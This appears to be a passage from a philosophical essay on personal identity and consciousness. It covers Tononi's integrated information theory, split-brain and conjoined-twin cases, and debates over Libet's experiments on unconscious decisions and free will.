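Tononi deals with nesting by a rule called exclusion: where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose that an organism scores 2, one part of its brain scores 3, and everything outside that part scores 1. (The numbers are invented.) The whole can score less than the part because the part may be joined to the rest by only a few connections, so that a cut between them makes little difference. The theory then proceeds as follows:

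1. The highest score is 3, so that part of the brain is conscious.
2. The organism shares elements with the part and has a lower score, so the organism is not conscious, although it would have been if the part had scored 1.
3. The search begins again among what is left. The remainder scores 1 and no longer has a stronger rival, so it is conscious too, but much less so.

On this theory, when a dog runs to its bowl, something inside the dog feels hungry, not the dog itself, and something else inside it may have a faint experience of its own. This is the opposite of the organism view. The theory also gives Parfit what Olson said he lacked, a principled way to pick out the part of the animal that thinks. But connections in the brain strengthen and weaken from moment to moment, so the boundary of that part may move, and it is doubtful that the part would stay the same long enough to be a person.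 Tononi and his colleagues also hold that only a system with the highest Φ exists in its own right, while the animal around it exists only from the point of view of an observer. This makes the theory a very clear target for the reification objection.

### Criticisms of the theory

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. A system with n elements contains 2ⁿ − 1 candidates for consciousness, including the whole system, and each has to be divided in every possible way. Ten elements give 1,023 candidates. The 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* give about 8 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Tononi and his colleagues therefore have to rely on approximations and on arguments about which kinds of wiring would score highly. They think the wiring at the back of the cortex would.

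The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that some very simple networks would also score highly. A large enough grid of logic gates, suitably wired, could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted this and said that such a grid would be conscious, while Aaronson took it as a refutation of the theory. It is at least a serious problem, because the theory's main support was supposed to be that it fits the cases we are sure about.

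In 2023 more than 100 academics signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), with Dennett among the co-authors, defend the charge in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* because they think the theory's core claims can't be tested even in principle. One argument of this kind is that engineers can replace a network whose signals loop back with a larger one whose signals only run forwards, and that gives the same responses to the same inputs. The looping network has a Φ (the theory's measure of integrated information) above zero and the larger one has a Φ of zero, so the theory counts only the first as conscious. But if the first reported pain, the second would too, so no experiment based on their reports or behaviour could show that only one was conscious. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness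 beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, question the charge and look for lessons in the dispute. "Pseudoscience" does seem the wrong word for a theory whose supporters have publicly made some predictions that could fail.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) tested Tononi's integrated information theory alongside the workspace theory. Tononi, the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene and researchers committed to neither theory agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was in view, but they did not. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The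 result counts against Tononi's account of where and how consciousness arises in the brain. It doesn't directly test his exclusion rule, which denies consciousness to the organism.

That rule also has strange consequences. If stronger connections between the part and the rest of the organism raised the whole's score to 4, the part would stop being conscious even if nothing inside it had changed. Schwitzgebel argues that if a country's citizens became so closely linked that the country's Φ exceeded theirs, they would all lose consciousness at once but keep talking about their experiences as before.

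Tononi justifies the rule by arguing that experience is definite. You have this experience, with these contents, and not also a smaller one that leaves out the colours. This plausibly describes your own experience, but it doesn't show that no other experience overlaps with it. If a part of your brain had a dimmer experience of its own, you wouldn't notice it, just as you don't notice anybody else's. So introspection can't justify the step in the toy case from "the part scores 3" to "the organism is not conscious".

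## Is a self one because its consciousness is one?

If part of your brain could have an experience that you never noticed, there might be two subjects in your brain, and it would be unclear why you still count as one self. One answer is that you have one stream of consciousness. A woman eating toast tastes the toast, hears the rain and worries about the gas bill, all as parts of a single experience. On this view, which goes back to Locke, there are as many selves as there are unified streams. The other answer is that she is one self because she is one organism. The taste and the worry are both hers because they belong to the same living body, whether or not they are parts of a single experience.

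Normally each organism has one stream of consciousness, so counting selves by streams gives the same number as counting them by organisms. Philosophers have looked for cases in which the numbers differ. Surgery for epilepsy may leave some patients with two streams, and some conjoined twins seem to be two people who share one body.

### The split brain

The corpus callosum, a band of about 250 million nerve fibres, joins the two hemispheres of the brain. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter recounts in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018) that the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted in 1860 that cutting it would divide the soul in two, as cutting a worm in half gives two worms. The psychologist William McDougall, who believed in something like a soul, was so sure of the opposite that he asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever became incurably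 ill. Sherrington never did, but surgeons later performed the operation on epilepsy patients to stop seizures spreading from one hemisphere to the other.

The first patients seemed almost unchanged. In 1962 a new patient, Bill Jenkins, took a test that involved arranging coloured blocks to match a pattern. Using both hands, he scored zero, but when the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen asked him to use only his left hand, he copied the patterns quickly. Bogen and Michael Gazzaniga, a student of the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, had guessed that the two hemispheres might now be working separately.

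Their tests rely on the way the body is wired. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field and controls mainly the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere produces speech. After the operation, information stays largely in the hemisphere that received it. Schechter describes a typical trial from Sperry's work:

1. The patient looks at a mark in the middle of a screen. A dollar sign flashes to the left of it and a question mark to the right.
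2. The experimenter asks what he saw. He says he saw a question mark, and that there was nothing on the left.
3. He closes his eyes, takes a pencil in his left hand and draws what he saw. He draws a dollar sign.
4. With his eyes still closed, he says "without hesitation" that he has drawn a question mark.
5. He opens his eyes and corrects himself. He may say that he drew the dollar sign by mistake, but he admits that there might have been one on the left of the screen.

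On the traditional interpretation, summarised on the Oxford University Press blog (2017), each hemisphere has become a separate conscious agent. One saw the dollar sign and drew it, and the other saw the question mark and spoke.

### Did the operation divide consciousness?

The psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged this interpretation in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. The patients could detect a stimulus anywhere in the visual field, and they did well above chance at identifying it and reporting its location and orientation. Whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right made no difference, even when they were confident of their answers. But they couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the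 operation leaves a single perceiver whose perceptions of the two sides are not integrated.

Gazzaniga and others replied in Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), *Unifying control over the body*. They thought that two perceivers could have produced the same results in any of three ways:

- Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. When a patient called JW saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, he used his left hand to draw a fire with a dog on top of it. He never drew a hot dog, so the two words seem to have met only on the paper.
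- Pathways beneath the cortex, which the surgeons leave intact, can carry crude information about where things are.
- Patients learn to give themselves cues, for example by tiny movements of the eyes or face. A patient called LB could name a number from 2 to 9 that flashed on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until one of them "stood out".

Pinto's group answered that their patients responded equally quickly with either hand, whereas cues should have produced a difference. But they had not reported how long the spoken answers took. The criticism shows only that the results are compatible with two cooperating perceivers. Volz and colleagues also cite direct evidence for a division. Patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was spread over both halves of the visual field, while people with intact brains gained nothing. This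 is strong evidence that two searches were going on at once, but weaker evidence of two streams of consciousness, because searching may not have to be conscious.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) is a review by twelve researchers from different sides of the dispute, including Pinto and Schechter. They agreed that the evidence could not settle how many conscious agents a patient has, and that every patient tested so far could detect and locate a flash anywhere in the visual field. So when earlier patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't tell what they had seen. Phillips makes a similar suggestion about blindsight.

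They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to show the choice by imagining something, which a scanner could decode from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres often chose differently, that would be good evidence of two agents. If they always agreed, that would be weaker evidence of one agent, since two agents with the same upbringing might have the same tastes.

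Evidence from newer patients is more complicated. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with a man called BT, who still had about a centimetre of his. BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025). The table shows correct answers out of total attempts.

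| Task | BT (1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the experimenter is holding up on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not available |
| Show on one hand where the experimenter touched the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, but she could point with her left thumb to exactly where someone had touched it. Bekir and colleagues conclude that the classic account was right and that nothing in their results suggests unified control of the body. The numbers are small, but TJ's 4 out of 30 is hard to explain away. However, Pinto's best-supported finding was that patients can detect and locate flashes, and Bekir and colleagues didn't test that. Their patients were also tested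 within three years of the complete operation, whereas Pinto's had many years to learn to cope.

BT's results are more surprising because textbooks say that the part he kept carries visual information. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in his two hemispheres was also coordinated normally. By then he had had about six years to adapt. The complete cuts had widely disrupted this coordination, although an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that some networks for sensation and movement seemed to survive them.

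This is awkward for anyone who counts selves by streams of consciousness. If a complete cut produces two streams, cutting one more centimetre might have turned BT into two selves. Fernandez reports that the researchers don't know whether unified consciousness is all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, there may sometimes be no exact number of streams.

### Two streams, or one that switches?

The case for two streams does not depend on any one experiment. Suppose that "key" flashes on the left of the screen and "ring" on the right. The patient says "ring" and picks out a picture of a key with her left hand. The philosopher Tim Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, sets out an argument along these lines:

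1. She has an experience of "key" and, at the same time, an experience of "ring".
2. She has no experience of "key" and "ring" together.
3. If two experiences belong to one stream, the person also has an experience of both contents together.
4. So her two experiences do not belong to one stream.

If this is right, the organism view can still say that there is one self, since there is one living body. But Schlicht argued that the organism is the subject for which an experience is like something. When the words flashed, there was something it was like for this patient to see "key" and something it was like to see "ring", but nothing it was like to see both. Her organism had both experiences without having them together, so belonging to one organism cannot be what unites the experiences of the woman eating toast.

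Bayne rejects the first premise. He thinks consciousness switches between the hemispheres, usually following the patient's attention, so that she is conscious of "key" at one moment and of "ring" at another. His best evidence comes from the psychologist Jerre Levy, who showed patients pictures made of two different half-faces joined down the middle. They usually pointed to or named one face, and never seemed to disagree with their own choice. If a second stream contained the other face, one would expect the patient at least to frown. Bayne adds that the operation leaves intact the structures beneath the cortex that keep a person awake.

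Bayne replies to the objection that patients ought to notice if their consciousness switches so often by saying that brain damage can hide such changes from people. For example, some Italian patients who ignored everything on their left imagined standing in the cathedral square in Milan and described only the buildings on the right. When they imagined facing the other way, they described the buildings they had left out and left out the ones they had described, and this didn't bother them.

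On Bayne's account, the man who drew the dollar sign has to be conscious of the question mark when he first speaks, perhaps of the dollar sign as he draws it, and then of the question mark again a few seconds later, with no memory of what he has just drawn. That is possible, but two streams explain it more simply. However, a two-stream account has more trouble explaining how patients drive, hold down jobs and strike their families as the same people as before. If Bayne is right, the split brain is no problem for the organism view, because there is one organism and one stream. But since both counts give one, the case is also no reason to count selves by organisms rather than by streams.

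### No whole number

In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, Nagel (1971) argued from the same evidence that patients are too well integrated in ordinary life to have two minds and too divided in the laboratory to have one. He concluded that they have no whole number of minds. The philosopher Michael Lockwood later described how this might work. A patient's gloom could be experienced together with the dollar sign, and also together with the question mark, without the two signs being experienced together.

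Bayne finds partial unity hard to conceive. He thinks we know from our own experience that if the gloom is experienced together with each sign, the signs must be experienced together too. But each of us knows this only from experiences that *are* together. In a dissertation on the intuition that consciousness is always unified, Salisbury (2023) treats partial unity as a serious possibility.

At a dinner for six, the people at one end may be discussing football and those at the other end a divorce, while a man in the middle joins in with both. Nobody minds if we can't say whether this is one conversation or two. iCog's *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* observes that we readily regard most things as both one whole and many parts, and that minds are the puzzling exception. Minds would be less puzzling if consciousness were an activity, since activities often have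 no exact number. Nagel's conclusion is a serious problem for somebody who thinks she is her consciousness, because she would have to accept that there might be no fact about whether she is one or two. The organism view is compatible with it, because there would still be one patient, whose experiences were partly divided.

### Two minds in one person

Schechter accepts that a split-brain patient has two minds, each of which thinks and acts for itself, but argues that the patient is one person. She calls the two thinkers R and L. In a post on The Brains Blog, *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, she points out that L, who does the talking, says "Why did I do that?" about things R has done, and never "She did it". You can normally tell yourself from other people because you feel your own body from the inside and move it at will, and can't do this with theirs. R and L feel and move the same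 body, so neither can tell itself from the other this way.

She thinks this matters because a person has to be able to think of herself as someone others think about. I can feel embarrassed in front of you, but R can't feel embarrassed in front of L, just as I can't feel embarrassed in front of my left hand. Since R and L can't live together as two people, they make up one.

Schechter answers the objection that L would notice somebody else moving the left hand by comparing L to an addict. An addict who gives up a drug, takes it and gives it up again within a few hours doesn't conclude that there is a second person in his body. He asks what is wrong with himself. This is convincing about how patients feel, but it makes the number of persons depend on a fragile habit of thinking of oneself as one person. One of the earliest patients briefly referred to herself in the third person after her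 operation. If L had learned to do this consistently, and R had learned to answer, it is hard to say why there would still be one person, and Schechter allows that we would then have the impression of two.

Her account supports the organism view of persons, since it holds that R and L are one person because they share a body. But it counts against the claim that the organism is the only thinker in the chair, which Olson's argument for animalism needs. Olson could answer that R and L are not thinkers, and that the animal does two separate lots of thinking.

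Daniel Dennett's account of the self also gives weight to what people say about themselves. He called the self a "center of narrative gravity". A broom's centre of gravity is the point at which you can balance it on a finger. The point is not a part of the broom, but it helps us predict when the broom will fall. Dennett thought that a self is a similar abstraction, the point around which the stories that a person tells, and that others tell about her, cohere. After the operation, the patient goes on telling one story. TJ, for example, failed to arrange blocks with her right hand, said that something was wrong with her eyes, and then arranged them easily with her left. Dennett thought the periods when the hemispheres act independently are too brief to build up a second biography.

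Dennett's account of the self as a centre of narrative gravity explains why a patient's family still thinks of her as one person, and it avoids making the self into a thing. But a centre of gravity can't have a headache, so the account doesn't explain who feels the patient's pain. A defender of the organism view can accept this account and add that the organism has the pain and tells the story.

### Conjoined twins

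Abigail and Brittany Hensel, conjoined twins born in Minnesota in 1990, have two heads but share one trunk, two arms and two legs. Each controls the arm and leg on her own side. They have learned to walk, swim and drive, they have different tastes, and almost everyone regards them as two people. But they seem to be one organism, because they share a bloodstream and the parts of their body work together to keep it alive. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan has used twins of this kind to argue that we are not organisms.

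The Hensels are a harder case for the organism view than any split-brain patient. A defender of the view can answer that they are two overlapping organisms, since they have two hearts and two spines as well as two brains. But the overlap is extensive, and probably no one would count two organisms if there were only one head. If the defender is really counting brains, he has conceded most of his opponents' case.

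Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head, but each has her own body. A bridge of tissue connects their brains, and their family says that one girl can sometimes tell what is in front of the other's eyes. If so, some experiences may belong to both girls' streams of consciousness. Counting selves by streams might then give an uncertain answer, while counting by organisms gives two, as people who meet the girls would say. But the evidence for shared experience is mostly informal, and the girls may be picking up on each other's slight movements, as LB picked up on his own.

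### One body to act with

In "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" (1989), a reply to Parfit, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that what makes a person one is practical, not the unity of their experience. If your two hemispheres disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, the two halves of your body would try to do different things, and neither hemisphere would get its way. They have to settle on one course because they share one body. The same is true of the conflicting desires of anyone with an intact brain. You may want both to stay in bed and to catch the train, but you can't do both, and when you decide, you treat the decision as yours and not as the victory of the stronger desire.

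She extends this to time. Most of what we do, such as training as a nurse or bringing up a child, takes years, so anyone who acts has to treat her future self as the one who will carry on what she has begun. Consciousness has no special role in this. Korsgaard treats it as a feature of things that animals do, such as looking and thinking, and its unity as the ability to coordinate those activities.

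Korsgaard's account suits the organism view because the body forces the decision. It also explains why a split-brain patient can be one person even if she has two streams of consciousness. But the need to act together isn't enough to make two people one. The Hensel twins have to agree every time they walk across a room, and they are still two people. Korsgaard could reply that the sisters agree by each taking account of what the other wants, while a person making up her mind has nobody to bargain with. That is a real difference, but it comes from each sister's ability to recognise the other, not from the number of bodies.

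Korsgaard's account therefore needs something like Schechter's. Some split-brain patients complain, especially soon after the operation, that the left hand unbuttons a shirt while the right hand is buttoning it. Such a patient still has to get dressed, and she thinks that something is wrong with her own hand, whereas Abigail Hensel, a conjoined twin, could blame her sister.

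## If a decision begins unconsciously, is it still mine?

When a woman wants both to stay in bed and to catch a train, on Korsgaard's account she treats the decision as hers, not as a victory for the stronger desire. A famous experiment seems to show that she is wrong. *Time of conscious intention to act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reported that the brain activity leading to a movement begins about a third of a second before people are aware of wanting to make it. This might suggest that her decision to get up was made unconsciously and that she only found out afterwards.

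### Libet's experiment

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow electrical change appears at the top of the scalp before people make a movement in their own time. They called it the readiness potential. It is faint, so researchers have to average the recordings of many movements to see it. The American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether the conscious wish to move comes before this change or after it. Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, describes how he tested nine people:

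1. The participant watched a spot of light go round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds, about 25 times as fast as a second hand.
2. She flicked her wrist whenever she felt the urge.
3. After each flick, she said where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.
4. Libet averaged the recordings from her scalp over 40 flicks at a time, lining them up on the moment at which her muscle became active.

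Libet also checked how well people could read the clock, by giving them weak electrical pulses on the hand at random moments. On average, they reported the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early, so he moved the times they gave for their wishes 50 milliseconds later.

| What happened | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| The readiness potential began, when the person had roughly planned when to move | 1,050 milliseconds |
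| The readiness potential began, when she had not planned it | 550 milliseconds |
| She became aware of wanting to move, by her own report | 200 milliseconds |
| She became aware of wanting to move, after the correction | 150 milliseconds |

Libet concluded that the brain starts even a free and spontaneous act unconsciously, about 400 milliseconds before the person knows that she wants to act. But he thought she could still consciously veto the movement in the 100 milliseconds after she becomes aware of wanting to act. In the last 50 milliseconds before the movement, it is too late to stop it. People in his experiments sometimes reported urges that they had suppressed. Libet thought a conscious veto suited traditional morality, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do.

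It is hard to argue that vetoing an action, unlike starting one, needs no unconscious preparation. In *Preconscious Free Will*, the psychologist Max Velmans points out that people who decide not to act have to consider what would happen if they did, which requires memory. It would be odd if this needed no unconscious preparation when a wish to flick the wrist takes 350 milliseconds of it. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let people choose between pressing a key at once and holding back for a moment, and found that brain activity before the signal to choose predicted their choice. Libet had argued that even if unconscious processes supply the considerations behind a veto, they need not settle the veto itself. That is possible, but he had no evidence for it.

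### Wegner's illusion

The Harvard psychologist Daniel Wegner concluded that conscious will is an illusion. He thought that unconscious processes produce both an action and the thought that comes just before it. We then infer that the thought caused the action, because it came first, it matched what we did and we could see no other cause. If you happened to think of a branch moving each time the wind was about to move it, you would soon feel that you were moving it.

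Wegner collected cases in which people act without feeling that they are acting. In the nineteenth century, groups hoping to contact spirits sat with their hands on a table, which sometimes began to move around the room. They sincerely denied pushing it, but when the physicist Michael Faraday put measuring devices between their hands and the table, he found that they were pushing it.

Such cases show that the feeling of doing something can be wrong. Wegner's critics say this doesn't mean the feeling is always wrong, just as a petrol gauge that sometimes sticks may be right most of the time. The philosopher Stephen Morris defends Wegner's inference on the grounds that scientists usually generalise from artificial cases, as Galileo did when he rolled balls down slopes to learn how things fall. Since the feeling has misled us in the cases studied, Morris thinks the burden is on Wegner's critics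 to find evidence that it is right in others. This is reasonable if flicking a wrist for no reason is as similar to choosing a career as a rolling ball is to a falling one, but researchers have to test whether it is. They also have to establish what the readiness potential is.

### A build-up of noise

Libet took the start of the readiness potential to be the start of an unconscious decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, proposed that it may not be the start of anything. In their model, a person moves when a fluctuating level of brain activity, x, reaches a threshold. From one short step of time, Δt, to the next, x changes by

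> (I − kx) Δt + c ξ √Δt

Here I is a steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a new random number at each step, and c sets the size of the random part. Without the random part, x would settle at I/k. The instruction in Libet's task was weak, since people could move whenever they liked, so in the model I/k is slightly below the threshold. The person therefore moves when the noise carries x over the threshold.

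Random fluctuations in brain activity can produce a readiness potential without any early decision. Suppose the sea rises and falls at random against a harbour wall and occasionally spills over. Averaging the water levels from the minute before each spill would give a smooth curve climbing to the top of the wall. It would be a mistake to say the spill began when the curve began to climb, because the water often rose as high at other times and fell back. Libet's recordings are open to the same mistake, because he kept only the stretches that ended in a movement. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, about a third of single recordings show a shift in the opposite direction from the average.

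*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes how Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by interrupting people. Participants pressed a button whenever they liked, but sometimes heard a sound and had to press at once. If the activity fluctuates all the time, some sounds will arrive when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those sounds. The researchers found that a slow drift like a readiness potential preceded the fast responses. It began well before the sound, when participants could not have been preparing to respond because they could not predict the sound.

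On this model, the decision to "move now" happens when the activity crosses the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts this about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is also Libet's corrected time for when his participants became aware of wanting to move. So the 400-millisecond gap between decision and awareness may not exist.

In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press a button in their own time and varied how well they could predict what they would perceive as a result. The readiness potential differed according to what people expected. Random fluctuations alone would not produce this difference, so some of the activity probably reflects preparation for the press. But a person can know what a button will do before deciding when to press it, so the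 finding doesn't support Libet's claim that the decision is made early. *Probing for intentions*, another recent study, found that the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of getting ready to move.

The accumulator model also doesn't explain every result of this kind. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned people as they chose whether to press a button with their left or right hand. They could predict the choice from patterns of brain activity up to ten seconds before the person consciously made it, but they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Somebody who has just pressed twice with her left hand may be leaning towards the right before she decides, and a prediction based on that leaning would often be wrong, as theirs was.

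A person may seem even less like the author of a movement if noise, rather than an unconscious decision, determines when she moves. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris’ “Free Will”*, answers this worry with an example. A space pirate will destroy the world unless you answer three questions correctly. After each question, a random event determines whether you must reply with your hands or your feet. If you succeed, you saved the world by knowing the answers, even though nobody could have predicted your movements. Similarly, Libet's participants had agreed to flick their wrists, and chance affected only when they did so.

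Morris describes two people who plan to rob a bank and are standing outside it when an unconscious process makes one go in and the other go home. Morris thinks neither acts freely, because each consciously settled only a general plan, and their plans were identical. This is a good objection to the claim that a conscious plan is always enough for control. But the robber differs from Libet's participants, because an unconscious process settles whether he robs the bank, not just when.

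### Choices that matter

Libet's participants had no reason to flick their wrists at one moment rather than another. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared choices like this with choices people had reasons for. They showed 18 people the names of two charities at a time and asked them to press a key for one or the other. In some rounds, the chosen charity would get $1,000, while in others each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

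When people's choice between charities decided where the money went, they took about 2.3 seconds and chose in line with their earlier ratings 91% of the time. When it didn't, they took about one second and matched their ratings 52% of the time, close to chance. On average, the usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the meaningful ones. In individual recordings, the downward slope typical of the potential appeared in 14 of 18 people for arbitrary choices, but in only 5 of 18 for meaningful ones.

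This is what the accumulator model predicts, since someone who cares which charity gets the money doesn't need noise to decide. The result makes it harder to generalise from wrist flicks to choices that we praise or blame. But it doesn't show that people make meaningful choices consciously. The readiness potential is only one signal, and weighing two charities presumably depends on a great deal of unconscious brain activity.

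*The performance of mind* argues that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move before any readiness potential began, when they listened to the instructions and agreed to follow them. At most, they became aware late of exactly when they would move.

### The hidden premise

Suppose that Libet had been right, and that every decision began with brain activity that the person was not aware of. We could still ask why this should mean that she did not make the decision. The argument that she did not goes like this:

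1. Brain activity of which she is unaware starts the movement.
2. Only what is present to her awareness belongs to her.
3. So something other than her starts the movement.

The experiments bear only on the first premise. People seldom state the second, but the conclusion depends on it or something like it. This reference calls it the purist conception of awareness. It treats a person's unconscious processes as outside causes, like a hand that pushes her from behind. If they are part of her, then she began the movement before she was aware of beginning it, which is surprising, but she is still the one who made it.

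An unconscious process can rule someone out as the author of a movement for reasons other than its being unconscious. If a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and his arm jerks, the patient didn't move it, because the surgeon caused the jerk. His unawareness isn't the reason, since he still wouldn't be the author if the surgeon had told him beforehand which wire she was going to use.

Libet came close to stating the premise. He considered Velmans's suggestion that a choice could be the person's own even if it began unconsciously, and rejected it because on that view the person "would only become aware of an unconsciously initiated choice". This assumes that the person who becomes aware is someone other than whoever made the choice. Libet's other argument doesn't depend on the purist conception. We don't blame people for what they do in an epileptic seizure, because they can't consciously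 control it, and he asked why we should treat an unconsciously initiated act differently. Someone could accept this argument and still say that the act was hers, though not free. So rejecting the purist conception settles who acted, but not whether she acted freely.

The purist conception also implies more than its users usually want to accept. A woman reading a newspaper isn't aware of how she recognises the words, and when she tells a friend about the story, she doesn't know how she finds the words she says. If only what is present to her awareness belongs to her, she hardly reads or talks, because something else does both and shows her the results. We don't need experiments with clocks and electrodes to reach this conclusion. Nobody is aware of everything that leads to a thought, so on the purist conception nobody has ever been the author of one.

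The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2005 that Libet was making an impossible demand. If a decision is mine only when I consciously control how it arises, I must first consciously decide what to decide. That earlier decision would also have to be mine, so I would need another before it, and so on without end.

### The conscious witness

The American writer Sam Harris accepts the consequences of the purist conception. In his book *Free Will* (2012), he says that his choice of coffee over tea was made for him by events in his brain that he, as "the conscious witness" of his thoughts and actions, could not inspect or influence. He adds that, as this witness, he no more initiates events in his prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important in planning, than he makes his heart beat.

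Dennett answers that Harris has shrunk himself to a point, a spectator in the Cartesian Theater waiting to hear what has been decided elsewhere. In Dennett's view, Harris's prefrontal cortex is part of the "I" that Harris is talking about. Dennett suggests replacing "I, as the conscious witness" with "my brain" in Harris's sentence. The claim then becomes that Harris's brain cannot initiate events in his prefrontal cortex, which is plainly false, since the prefrontal cortex is part of the brain.

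Dennett also argues that Harris can influence the processes behind his choice of drink, though only in advance, for example by reminding himself that coffee keeps him awake. A tennis player can't deliberate about whether to lob once the serve is on its way. She has practised for years so that she won't have to, and nobody concludes that her strokes are involuntary. This is the better of Dennett's two replies because it doesn't depend on what "I" refers to. Even someone who feels like a mere witness can observe that her decision last week to practise has changed how she plays today.

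In the book, Harris had anticipated an answer like Dennett's. He says that people feel identical to "a certain channel of information in their conscious minds", and that Dennett changes the subject by telling them they are more than this. We are also made of stardust, Harris says, but we don't feel like stardust, and being made of it isn't the basis of our moral intuitions or criminal law.

People may well feel this way, but that doesn't make the feeling correct. People once took it for granted that the sun went round the earth, and the astronomers who corrected them were still talking about the same sun. Dennett adds that Harris is inconsistent, because he argues that the popular idea of the self is incoherent and then objects when somebody replaces it with a better one.

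Harris has a point about what Dennett is defending. Dennett agrees with him that the conscious mind does not start every action, and offers readers who had hoped it did something else to care about. Whether Dennett can still call this "free will" depends on what most people mean by the words. He cites a study by the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which 60% to 80% of people gave answers that fit Dennett's view. But the participants answered questions about freedom, not about what they feel identical to, so the study doesn't refute Harris's claim about how people experience themselves.

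Someone can agree with all of Dennett's criticisms without accepting the organism view. The prefrontal cortex is part of the brain, so a person who thinks she is a brain can give the same reply. Dennett extends the self beyond awareness, but we need other arguments to decide how far it extends.

### Three kinds of conscious process

Velmans agrees with Libet that the wish to flick one's wrist arises from earlier processing that is not itself conscious, which he calls preconscious. He also thinks that the choice is the person's own, because an agent includes her unconscious and preconscious mind as well as her conscious sense of herself. He makes this easier to accept by separating three things that people might mean when they call a mental process conscious:

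- The person is conscious of the process. When she plans a journey in her head, she can follow some of the steps.
- The process results in a conscious experience, even if she can't follow its steps, as when she recognises printed words.
- Consciousness affects the process and helps to carry it out.

Velmans thinks that a voluntary choice is a conscious process because it results in an experience of choosing and the person can follow some of it. He denies that the experience carries out the choice. Being conscious of paint drying doesn't make it dry. An experience that results from a process comes too late to help carry it out.

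Someone who rejects the purist conception can accept this and still trust the feeling of being in control. Velmans thinks the feeling is usually accurate. A person with Parkinson's disease doesn't feel that she is choosing to make her hand tremble, and she isn't. When you feel free to choose between tea and coffee, you usually are, because a process in you is comparing them based on what you want. The feeling can be wrong, as when an amputee feels that he can move his missing hand.

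Velmans's argument that experience never carries anything out is weaker, because some mental processes go differently when we are conscious of what they deal with. In Debner and Jacoby's experiment, people could avoid using a word they had just been shown only when they were aware of having seen it. Velmans would say that the brain processes that go with the awareness made the difference, not the experience. But that treats the experience as something separate from those processes. If being aware of the word is something a person does, and those processes are how she does it, then her being aware of the word made a difference. Velmans himself sometimes says something close to this, since he holds that experience and brain activity are two aspects of one mind. In *Why conscious free will both is and isn't an illusion*, Velmans (2005) says that the everyday story, in which people act because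 of their conscious wishes, is compatible with a scientific account of the brain.

### The sleepwalker

If my unconscious processes are part of me, I may be responsible for too much. Morris asks about someone who kills while sleepwalking. The processes that guide a sleepwalker's movements can be as sophisticated as the ones that guide people through an ordinary day, and Dennett counts those everyday processes as part of the self. So it is not obvious how Dennett can deny that the sleepwalker killed of his own free will.

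In 1987 a Canadian named Kenneth Parks got up in the night, drove about 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' house, killed her mother and badly injured her father. He had been on good terms with them. A jury accepted that he had been asleep throughout and acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

Morris grants that Dennett has a likely answer. Dennett thinks people are responsible for an act if they would accept punishment for it, or ought to, in exchange for living in a society with rules. A sleepwalker would reasonably refuse punishment, because he had no control over what he did.

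But Morris thinks that accepting punishment is a poor test of deserving it. He imagines a man who grew up in a society where commoners must die if they touch royal property. The man wholeheartedly believes in this rule. One day he is thirsty and drinks from an ordinary-looking cup he finds by a river. It belongs to the king, and the guards seize him. He agrees that he must die, but he plainly doesn't deserve to.

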